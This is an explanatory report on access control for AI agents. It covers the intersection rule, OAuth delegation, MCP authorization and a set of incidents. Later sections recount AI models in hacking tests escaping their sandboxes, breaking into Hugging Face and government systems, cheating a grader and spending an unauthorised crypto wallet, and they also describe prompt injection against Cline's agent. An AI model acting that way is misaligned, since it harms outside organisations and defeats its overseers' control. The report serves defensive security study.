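In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a similar problem in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for agents. Amazon's starter toolkit sets up an agent and creates its permissions automatically. The toolkit applied these permissions to every resource of the same kind in the customer's AWS account, not just the agent's own. One agent could therefore start any other agent, or download any packaged program the company stored there. It could also run code through other agents' code interpreters, which have their own permissions, possibly broader than the agent's.

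An agent also only needed to know the identifier of another agent's memory to read or alter it, because the permission covered every memory in the account. These identifiers were hard to guess, but the researchers found one in the packaged software that the agent could download.

AWS told Unit 42 that companies should never use the automatically created roles in production, and it added a warning to its documentation. The warning helps developers who read it, but the toolkit is meant to save them from setting up permissions by hand, and a working test version can easily end up in production.

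Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no programming. An agent can run with its maker's credentials, and Microsoft says every user then inherits the maker's permissions. If the maker works in finance, for example, an employee in sales may be able to ask the agent for financial records. The maker's permissions may be far broader than most users' own, even though they don't combine everyone's rights.

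People disagree about how often this happens by default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio uses the maker's credentials unless someone changes the setting. According to Microsoft's documentation, the default is the user's own credentials, and makers see a warning if they switch. But Microsoft's list of common mistakes gives the maker's credentials as the default for "certain tools", so the default may depend on the tool.

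One example on Microsoft's list is a help desk agent that a support team member connects to a company database. The employee turns off authentication, assuming that only colleagues will use the agent. Anyone with the link can then ask it for information from the database. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one.

Microsoft has also started giving agents their own identities, but its first version had a flaw in the role for managing them. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* found that someone with this role, which Microsoft had meant to restrict to agents, could take over software accounts unrelated to agents and act with those accounts' permissions. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and Microsoft fixed it on 9 April, according to The Hacker News (2026).

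### How much excess permission do accounts have?

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies gave permissions to broad roles instead, because nobody could issue an employee new permissions for every task. An account set up this way usually has some permissions the current task doesn't require.

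The most detailed measurement covers cloud programs in general. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. They compared the permissions each application's code required with those its developers had requested, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median number granted was nine, and the median number required was one.

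The averages are far higher because some developers used wildcards, which grant a whole category of permissions. The 184 applications with wildcards received an average of 2,878 permissions, compared with about 15 for the 605 without them. Seven applications had unrestricted access to the AWS account. Most of the developers had also written one policy for all the functions in an application, so each function got the permissions of all the others, much as agents do when they share a service account.

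These figures may overstate the excess somewhat. The researchers' software can miss a request that an application makes through another company's code, and would then count a necessary permission as unnecessary. When the researchers removed the permissions it had flagged from five applications, they found one function that stopped working for this reason, but deployment problems kept them from testing many of the other functions on AWS itself.

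There is less evidence about agents. *SkillScope* (2026) studied agent skills, packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. In three categories alone, it found 4,569 skills that contained actions beyond what the skill needed, mostly in their written instructions rather than their code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions such as running other programs. Many of the applications presumably need these functions, so the counts measure how much power they use rather than how much is excessive.

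Models often use more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the 11 models tested chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, so a company can't count on an agent to leave its extra permissions unused.

Security vendors also report figures on agents' accounts, but they sell products that find excess permissions, and their customers may not be typical. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) says that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could use. In 2025, Tenable reported that 77% of organisations using Vertex AI Workbench, Google's service for writing and running machine learning code, had at least one workspace on the default service account.

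None of these measurements would reveal the problem with the agent that serves 200 employees. Its account has access to 600 folders, each of which some employee needs. An audit for unused permissions would find nothing to remove, and a temporary worker could still read all 600 through the agent.

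## Can checking whom the agent acts for prevent misuse?

A company can stop the temporary worker from reading all 600 folders by having the agent's software send the worker's identity with each request. The file service then allows a request only if both the agent and the person it acts for have permission. This is the main fix within identity-based authorization, which allows a request because the authenticated account has permission. It works well against users who use an agent's permissions to exceed their own, but it is much less effective against a stranger whose text reaches the agent.

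### The intersection rule

Siu and colleagues represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (user, database) is in R if the user may access the database. When an employee without access to salary records asks an agent to show everyone's pay, the set looks like this:

- (employee, HR database) ∉ R
- (agent, HR database) ∈ R

Their definition of a confused deputy attack is exactly this combination. It follows that a service can prevent the attack by requiring both pairs. If P(x) is everything that x may do, an agent working for a user may do only

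P(user) ∩ P(agent).

The employee's query fails because the first pair is missing, but the same query from an HR manager succeeds. In the company with 200 employees, the temporary worker can use the agent to open 100 folders and a permanent employee can use it to open 150, just as they could without it.

The rule can be too strict. Suppose an employee asks for the average salary in their department, which the company is willing to disclose. The agent would have to read individual salaries to calculate it, which the rule forbids. The company could build a separate tool that employees can call and that returns only averages. The tool would read the database on its own authority, much as Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics. Someone would have to make sure the tool reveals nothing else, such as one person's salary through the average for a one-person department.

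The rule also has to cover what the agent remembers. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, the cooking assistant stores one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user. Similarly, an agent that fetched salaries for the HR manager in the morning could repeat them to an employee in the afternoon without querying the database again. Siu and colleagues also require permission for each flow of information from a source to a recipient. They point out that current benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, so they can't detect this kind of leak.

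### Impersonation and delegation

A service can apply the intersection rule only if it knows both the user's identity and the program's. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. In impersonation, the program gets a token that identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the program from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token identifies both.

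| Arrangement | Whom the service sees | Whose permissions it can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its own account | The agent | The agent's |
| Impersonation | The user | The user's |
| Delegation | The user and the agent | Both |

Impersonation is enough to stop the salary query, because the service checks the employee's permissions and rejects the request. But the service can't apply a limit specific to the agent. Suppose the HR manager is allowed to change salaries, but the company wants the agent only to read them. The service treats the agent's request as the manager's and allows the change. The company can still prevent this with a token that has a read-only scope, but then it relies on the token's issuer to set the limit. The service's log will also show the manager, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether the manager or the agent changed a salary.

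A delegation token names the user in its subject field and the agent in a field called "act", for actor. This lets the service apply the intersection rule, but the standard does not require it to. A service that checks only the user's permissions will treat a delegation token much like an impersonation token.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange is the procedure for getting either kind of token. An agent could use it as follows:

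1. The user logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that represents the user.
2. The software sends that token to an authorization server, which issues tokens, along with a token for the agent and the name of the service it wants to call.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user. The user's token can list who may do so.
4. The server issues a new token for the service, ideally with fewer permissions and a short life. One example in the standard expires after a minute.

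If the software leaves out the agent's own token in step 2, the result can only be impersonation.

An agent can easily request more access than it needs. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination of them. If an agent needs to read an inbox and write to a calendar, and asks for both in one request, it is asking for four permissions, including permission to write to the inbox. The authorization server can refuse, but it may have no way to determine which combinations the agent needs.

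The exchange also doesn't link the two tokens, so if the company cancels the user's original token, the new one may keep working until it expires.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol adopts parts of OAuth and adds its own rules. The current specification took effect on 28 July 2026. In it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client, the program that connects the model to a tool server, to name that server whenever it requests a token, using a parameter from another OAuth standard, RFC 8707. The tool server must reject any token meant for a different service. Otherwise, someone running a malicious tool server could use the tokens it receives elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that tying a token to one server in this way depends on the authorization server supporting it.

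The specification also bans token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the client's token to another service. To call a customer database, for example, the tool server must get a separate token from the database's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. The database might accept the token as if the tool server had already checked it, its logs might show the wrong program as the source of requests, and a thief with a stolen token could use the tool server to extract data.

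The ban does not ensure that the user's identity reaches the database. A tool server could comply by getting its second token through an exchange that preserves the user's identity, or by logging in to the database with its own service account. With the service account, the database can identify only the tool server, so the tool server becomes a confused deputy unless it checks the user's permissions itself.

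Authorization is still optional in MCP, and these rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A tool server that exchanges text directly with a client on the same computer is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead, so the user's other programs may determine what it can do.

To limit permissions, the specification lets a client start with few scopes and request more when a server refuses a call. At each refusal, the client requests the new scopes plus all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any it still needs. As a result, permissions tend to accumulate. If a user asks an agent to edit one document, the agent may still have permission to edit documents an hour later, when it is summarising one from a stranger.

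Companies can also choose tool servers for their employees. The Model Context Protocol project's blog describes a stable extension that lets a company assign these servers through its identity provider, the system that handles employee logins. Employees get their servers at first login without authorising each one. The security team can set the rules in one place, but an employee may not know what the agent can reach.

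### A proxy that reuses consent

MCP's security guidance describes a confused deputy problem that arises even when every service identifies the user correctly. An MCP proxy server connects many client programs to an outside service, such as a file store. The proxy uses the same ID with that service for every client.

Suppose a user connects an assistant through the proxy and approves its access to the file store. The file store's authorization server saves a cookie in the user's browser so the user won't have to approve access again. But the approval is for the proxy's ID, which all the clients share. An attacker can register another client with the proxy and persuade the user to click a link. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gets access to the user's files.

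The proxy is the confused deputy here, because it lets a client the user has never heard of benefit from an approval the user gave to a different client. It doesn't check whether the user approved this particular client, so the guidance requires it to keep a list of approved clients for each user and to ask for the user's consent before sending them to the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and where the tokens will go.

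The attack requires a shared ID, clients that can register themselves, remembered consent and a proxy that doesn't request consent for each client. The July 2026 specification deprecates this form of self-registration but keeps it for compatibility with older systems, so proxies that support it still need to request that consent.

### Drafts for agents acting for users

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards. As of early December 2026, its proposals for agents acting for users are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless updated. The drafts differ on how much is missing.

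In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue for combining existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. Their employers include Amazon's AWS, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. They treat an agent as ordinary running software with its own identity and short-lived credentials. They say services should consider the user the agent acts for when deciding on a request, and should record that user in their logs. The draft also forbids giving the model any access to credentials, so that injected text can't make the model reveal them. It is informational, so it isn't meant to become a binding standard, and the July version expires on 7 January 2027.

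In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) report "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth 2.0 and what agents require. They want the IETF's OAuth group to develop new extensions.

Several drafts address narrower gaps. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that a user's consent should name the specific agent, but the draft expired in February 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aimed to make different kinds of token represent the actor consistently, and that version expired on 1 November. Two newer drafts combine existing parts of OAuth. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) covers evidence of consent and delegation through several agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers consent and the narrowing of permissions at each exchange, and this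 version expires on 3 March 2027.

A developer who wants to build delegation today can use token exchange, a finished standard, but will have to choose many of the rules.

### Close's argument against access lists

In *ACLs Don't*, a 2009 paper from HP Laboratories, Tyler Close argues that no such standard could be enough if services keep using access control lists (ACLs) to make decisions. He argues that a list can't give correct answers when more than two principals are involved, because information the decision requires gets lost as one party passes a message to another. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, rejected the paper.

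One of Close's examples is cross-site request forgery (CSRF). *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) defines this as a malicious website causing a user's browser to perform an unwanted action on a site that trusts it. Suppose Alice has logged in to her bank's website. Her browser stores a cookie and attaches it to every request it sends to the bank. Alice then visits another site, whose page makes her browser send the bank a request to pay that site's owner, with the cookie attached.

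Schneier explains in *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* that websites typically verify that a request came from an authorised user's browser, but not that it came from the user. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, describe the cookie as ambient authority and the browser as a confused deputy.

The bank's list contains a rule that Alice may make payments from her account. Compare what it has to decide in the two cases:

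| Who chose the payee | What the bank checks against its list | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice, pay, Alice's account | Allow |
| The other site | Alice, pay, Alice's account | Refuse |

The entries in the middle column are identical, so any rule that depends only on them must give the same answer in both cases. The bank could remove Alice's permission, but then she couldn't pay her bills. A more detailed list doesn't help unless the bank also learns who chose the payee.

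Gallo puts this in general terms. Let ℓ be the lineage of an action, meaning the chain of steps that caused it. If a policy A ignores the lineage, then for any operation o, resource r and lineages ℓ and ℓ′,

A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′).

Such a policy can't distinguish a payment that Alice requested from one that she didn't.

### Do origin checks solve the problem?

Websites defend against CSRF by checking which site a request came from. With an origin check, the browser reports which site's page produced the request, and a bank refuses requests from sites it doesn't recognise. With an anti-forgery token, the bank puts a secret, unpredictable value in its own payment form and refuses any payment that arrives without it. The browser stops other sites from reading the bank's pages, so they can't copy the value.

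These defences suit a bank that accepts payments only from its own pages, but they have gaps. Zeller and Felten note that their recommended server-side protection does not stop an attacker who actively interferes with the network, and Czeskis and colleagues found existing defences lacking in coverage or ease of deployment. A website can still use these defences without abandoning access lists. Close's argument is partly right, though, because the bank then relies on information that isn't in its list.

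Adam Barth, a web security researcher, had proposed the origin check as a robust defence. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied in a December 2009 email to a web standards group that it "merely moves the original problem around without solving anything" (Miller, 2009).

The problem could move to another website. Suppose the bank also accepts payment requests from an accounting website that Alice uses. Suppliers upload invoices there, and one uploads an invoice with a false account number. When the accounting website asks the bank to pay it, the request carries Alice's cookie and comes from a website the bank recognises, exactly as it would for a genuine invoice. The bank can now tell which site sent the request, but not whose instructions the site was following.

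In the same discussion, Close concluded more generally that access lists are inherently vulnerable to "CSRF-like problems" when there are more than two parties. Part of the dispute is about what counts as CSRF. Barth (2010) defined it as an attacker injecting network requests through the user's browser. By that definition, the false invoice is a different problem, and the origin check worked as intended. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple was also unconvinced that the papers Miller cited had settled how to design secure systems. Stachowiak said one camp in the debate wanted to build on the model the web was probably stuck with and find practical ways to reduce its risks.

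That approach is reasonable for a bank's own payment form, but an AI agent is more like the accounting website, since its job is to read material from many people and act on it. Naming the agent in a token identifies who sent the request, as an origin check does, but not whose words prompted it. Anti-forgery tokens also work less well for agents. They rely on the browser to keep one site's page from reading another's, and a language model has no such barrier between the user's request and a stranger's email.

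### When the user already has permission

The intersection rule refuses the employee's salary query, but it can't stop a stranger's email from getting an agent to forward the user's private messages. Both permissions are present:

- (user, mailbox) ∈ R
- (agent, mailbox) ∈ R

The service never checks the stranger, who isn't named in the request.

Better credentials don't stop an agent from misusing its own access. Some tokens work only for a program that holds a particular secret key, which makes stolen copies useless, but Gallo points out that the rightful holder can still use such a token for the wrong request. Keeping credentials away from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, stops it from revealing them but not from requesting a harmful action.

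To catch the forwarded mail, a system would need to identify which text led to the action and where that text came from. Siu and colleagues define a function for each of these tasks, and call the functions oracles because practical systems can only approximate them. Surapani and colleagues say that an access decision has to combine a record of who delegated authority to whom with a record of where content came from. An inbox appears in both records because the user lets the agent read it and strangers can write to it.

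Even an agent that knows exactly who gave an instruction might not know whether to follow it. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment methods. The user is allowed to use that payment method, and buying the ingredients serves the task. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But their formal definition allows the purchase, because it accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task. The definition needs this exception so that the agent can follow harmless instructions, such as oven temperatures, but it has no separate test for instructions that serve the task but that the source had no right to give.

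### How the read-only limit gets lost

Agents often pass work to other agents, known as sub-agents, and a limit can disappear on the way. In Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, a user wants a summary of the invoices in an inbox and ends up with a finance agent acting on a stranger's instructions. With delegation tokens, it could happen like this:

1. The mail agent gets a token that names the user and the mail agent. Its only scope is reading mail.
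2. An email contains an instruction to pay a new account. The mail agent hands this to the finance agent as a task, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary.
3. The finance agent exchanges the token for one that works at the payment service. The authorization server confirms that the user may make payments and that the finance agent may act for the user, and issues a token with permission to pay.
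4. The payment service checks the user and the finance agent. Both have permission, so it makes the payment.

Step 3 removes the read-only limit. The authorization server could have refused to issue a token with permissions that the old one lacked, but the token exchange standard leaves that to the server's policy.

The payment service can't recover the limit in step 4. The new token may list the mail agent as an earlier actor, but Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only" and that services must not consider them in access decisions. The list also names the earlier actors but not their scopes. Even if a company had a rule that the mail agent must never cause a payment, a payment service that follows the standard would not apply it.

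Including every agent in the intersection would have stopped the payment. If the mail agent may only read mail, then

P(user) ∩ P(mail agent) ∩ P(finance agent)

does not contain permission to pay. Gallo's model goes further and starts from the permissions selected for the request, which may be far fewer than the user has. If C₀ is that starting set and Cᵢ is the set at step i, the model requires

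Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

With C₀ = {(read, inbox)}, no later agent can acquire permission to pay, and a permission that one agent drops can't come back.

This is harder to apply across real services, because a mail system and a payment system describe permissions in different terms. Someone has to write rules to translate between them, and Gallo acknowledges that a translation that is too permissive would grant extra authority. The paper also leaves the cryptographic proof linking each step to the previous one to a companion design.

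According to an IETF draft on chains of actors, token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path across several exchanges. The draft offers six ways to do so, which differ in whether the earlier path is only declared or also verified, and in how much of it each service can see. Showing the full path helps a service enforce rules about earlier agents, but it also reveals which agents a company uses and how they work together. Another approach is to use attenuated tokens, which carry their limits with them.

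All of these methods need a limit that software can read. If the mail agent starts with a token for full access to the mailbox and the payment service, the read-only limit exists only in the wording of the user's request, and a later token exchange has no such limit to preserve.

The limit may also permit the attack. If the user asks the agents to pay this month's invoices and a stranger has sent a false one, every permission set in the chain allows payment, so the payment service could detect the fraud only by checking the account number.

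## What harm has been done through agents' access?

In spring 2026, thousands of people may have lost control of their Instagram accounts because Meta's AI support system did not properly check an email address. This is the clearest public example of harm from an agent using its access for the wrong person. In other incidents, attackers used stolen credentials, or an agent did damage with no attacker involved.

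### Instagram's account recovery tool

Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). One of its jobs was to help people who were locked out of their accounts. SecurityWeek reports that it had access to the account management systems for this purpose.

A user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link, which should have gone only to the address Meta had on file. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system did not properly verify the address and sent links to addresses not connected to the account. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and, unless the owner had extra protection, log in.

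The attackers had no rights over these accounts, but the system could use Meta's own authority to reset the passwords, and it did so without confirming that the person asking was the owner. A successful attacker could see the owner's direct messages, contact details, date of birth and linked accounts. Meta says it doesn't know what information, if any, the attackers looked at. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers got into the accounts of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

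*Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the Meta breach, which is dated 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The number of stolen accounts may be lower. In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners, and it probably counted the national total the same way.

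Sources disagree about when the attacks ended. Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it identified the attacks. Whittaker writes that they lasted into the first week of June, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports takeovers a day after Meta declared the problem fixed. The attacks may also have begun before the stated start date, since Tangermann cites messages among hackers suggesting that the flaw was already several months old.

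Early reports also conflict with Meta on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from the user's phone, stopped the attackers. SecurityWeek wrote that the attack bypassed this protection, and Tangermann wrote that attackers could complete the second step after changing the email address. Meta's letter says they could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The letter is better evidence because Meta could examine its own systems and was making a formal statement to a state official. It may also explain the earlier reports, since the system could apparently reset a password even on a protected account. An owner might therefore have found the password changed even though the attacker never got in.

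Meta removed the tool and the faulty code, and cancelled the reset links the tool had generated. It also made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again before using them. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, reports that Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms.

### Was the Instagram tool a confused deputy?

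SecurityWeek calls the flaw a classic confused deputy, and Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) uses the same term. In its letter, Meta says "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path.

Both descriptions can be right. Meta's recovery system as a whole meets Gallo's condition for a confused deputy, whether the fault was in the language model or in the code around it. The case also passes Gallo's narrower tests, because the attacker chose the account and had no right to cause the reset. Hardy's compiler had also worked as designed. Still, saying that Meta's tool worked properly is odd, since its purpose was to return accounts to their owners.

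The two accounts suggest different fixes. Malwarebytes writes that nobody had taught the chatbot to verify that it was talking to the real owner, which implies that better training would have helped. Meta's explanation implies that ordinary code should have compared the two addresses. Code is safer for this check because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the request is. The attackers made the kind of request the tool was built to handle but supplied the wrong address, so they apparently didn't need prompt injection.

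The intersection rule, under which an agent may do only what both it and its user are allowed to do, would have been difficult to apply here. Someone who can't log in has no authenticated identity whose permissions the system could check. The system has to rely on matching an address to the one on file instead, so an error in that one check can give a stranger the whole account.

### Cline's issue-triage agent

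Cline is an AI coding tool. In December 2025 its developers added an automated GitHub workflow that used Anthropic's model Claude to sort issues, according to Cline's account of the incident, quoted in the links blog skybrian-links (2026). Since the issues came from the public, the agent was reading text from strangers.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*, an unknown person reportedly obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software by combining prompt injection against Cline's agent with a weakness in the project's build process. On 17 February 2026, someone used a token for npm, a public registry of software packages, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the user had not asked for.

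The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Cline then published a clean version, deprecated the unauthorised one and revoked the token. Cline says that the attacker delivered no malicious code and that its code editor extensions were never affected. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, describes the added installation step.

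skybrian-links expresses doubt that installing OpenClaw was benign. OpenClaw can read a user's messages and run commands, and the copies installed that day probably still had the gateway flaw that its developers fixed later in the month. But people who installed it didn't necessarily run it or connect it to private accounts, so the damage to most users was probably small.

The agent's job was to sort issues, which does not require permission to publish software. But the two jobs were not separated well enough to stop a stranger's text in the sorting job from leading to the publishing credentials. According to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*, an entry in a little-known catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, Cline had removed the workflow before the unauthorised release but had not revoked its npm credential. If that is right, turning off the agent ended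 the prompt injection but left a working token with whoever had taken it.

The attack therefore used a confused deputy, in the broad sense that includes prompt injection, to steal a token. The attacker could then publish the package with that token, without manipulating an agent. A check on the agent's tool calls might have prevented the theft, but by February only revoking the token could have prevented its use.

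### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

The August 2025 attack on customers of Salesloft's Drift was credential theft, not a confused deputy attack. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift held tokens that gave it access to those records.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that, from about 8 to 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft later took the chatbot offline.

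The attackers had the tokens and contacted Salesforce themselves, so they did not have to send Drift a misleading request or get a language model to choose an action. Nothing checked whether the program presenting a token was really Drift. A token tied to a secret key would have helped, provided the attackers had not stolen the key as well. It would not have protected Instagram's users, because Meta's own system made those changes.

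The permissions on Drift's tokens did determine how much a thief could copy, though, and the recovery system's access determined how many accounts a stranger could ask for.

### Meta's internal agent

An agent can also expose data when nobody is trying to misuse it. In March 2026, an internal Meta agent caused a critical security incident by exposing sensitive user data to unauthorised people, according to a report by The Information that Tangermann summarises.

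Tangermann does not say whose account the agent used, how long the exposure lasted or what Meta changed. The agent may have read data with its own permissions and passed it on, as the shared agent for 200 employees could. It may instead have changed who had access, or led an employee to do so. Checking each reader's permissions would address the first case but not the other two, because the permissions being checked would already have been changed.

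### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious known case without an attacker happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises.

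The agents used authority that belonged to several other parties. An internal package service had internet access to download software, and the agents made it a confused deputy by getting it to send requests that they had no permission to make themselves. They also found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and later took more powerful credentials from Hugging Face's own servers.

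The agents used these to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of computers managed together). They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Dubach (2026) says the agents' access included five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories, and that Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software change had shipped.

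In its first report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They only read from two of the accounts, stored data in the third, and passed traffic through the fourth. The agents also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

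The agents' activity at Hugging Face ran from about 9 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the activity, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. One of its teams had seen models getting forbidden internet access in late May, and the company had opened a security incident on 5 July after the package service failed. But those leading the response did not realise how far the agents had gone, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

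Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and doing so didn't improve their scores. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they kept going on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company might be unauthorised.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. It also began building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. These measures address both the agents' access and their behaviour. However, Hugging Face could not tell from a valid credential that its holder was an agent in someone else's test.

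### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI then reviewed earlier tests and training runs, and found in mid-August that a model had entered Australian government systems on 18 June. One was a website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent used no private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch. It therefore used the website's own access to files, rather than permissions the government had given a user.

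The OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the government does not believe the agent reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI also found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised, while Bot Mutiny says the model reached four systems in all.

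OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and several weeks after discovering it. It sent the notice to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read it the next day but did not notify Australia's cyber security agency until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government. OpenAI has said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

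By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had often taken months to discover them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In another, on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered that payment in September.

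The model that used the wallet had questioned whether it had permission, but reasoned that the information needed to use the wallet was public and that the money was "effectively abandoned". It treated its ability to spend the money as evidence that it was allowed to. A cryptocurrency payment system can't correct that mistake, because it accepts a payment from anyone who has the right key.

OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It has also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

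### Anthropic's tests and internal use

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests.

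The models differed in what they reached and in how they responded to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows from a production database | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a harmful package it had published, and further systems at a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
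| An internal research model | One company's application on the internet | Concluded that the system was real and stopped |

In some cases the organisations had easily guessed passwords or services that required no login. In the Mythos 5 incident, the harmful package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. The security company's scanner installed the package automatically, which gave the model credentials that it used to go further.

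The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests when it found the first signs of a problem, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside providers of test environments.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In a September follow-up, it was more critical of the models, which it said tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. The earlier explanation still matters for access control, because a properly isolated network would have kept all three models away from real companies regardless of how they interpreted that evidence.

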